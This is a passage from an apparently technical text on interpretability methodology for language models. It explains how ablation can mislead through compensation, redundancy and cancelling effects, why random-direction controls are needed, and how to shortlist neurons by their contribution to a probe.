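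Ablation can also make a component look unimportant when the model does use it. One reason is that other parts of the model compensate. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy because those layers had largely recovered the information. Redundant neurons have a similar effect. Removing any one of the six neurons that help predict "an" made almost no difference.

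The effects of features can also cancel out. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, removing 96 shared features from Gemma flipped 31% of the answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the last 30 had pushed in the opposite direction. Testing only the full set would have underestimated the effect of the first 96. Testing groups of several sizes makes this mistake less likely.

The opposite mistake is to treat general damage as evidence of a specific function. Removing 675 random directions from BERT more than halved its accuracy, so the effect of removing a property is informative only when compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Even with that control, an effect shows only that the output depends on the component. For example, the three attention heads in the CountDown model are necessary for it to accept a solution, but they may not be sufficient.

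### Value vectors chosen by similarity

The same reasoning applies to a neuron with activation m and value vector v. If the probe reads the residual stream at that point, the neuron changes the probe's score by m(v·w). It changes the output score by about m(g·v). The cosine similarity between v and w doesn't depend on m or g. A value vector whose cosine with w is 0.3 would stand out in GPT-2 medium, but 91% of its squared length is perpendicular to w, and that part may affect the output more than the part along w.

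The patching results for toxic neurons fit this account, since the probe direction selected the right neurons there only in combination with their activations.

A better shortlist would therefore rank neurons by how much m(v·w) differs between texts with and without the behaviour, keeping positive and negative contributions separate. It should also stay much the same when the researcher changes the penalty on the probe's weights or uses the difference of averages instead. The shortlisted neurons then need a causal test in their own layers, in groups of several sizes, with each group compared to the same number of other neurons whose contributions have similar length. If removing the shortlisted neurons changes the probe's score but not the text the model writes, they explain the score but not the behaviour.
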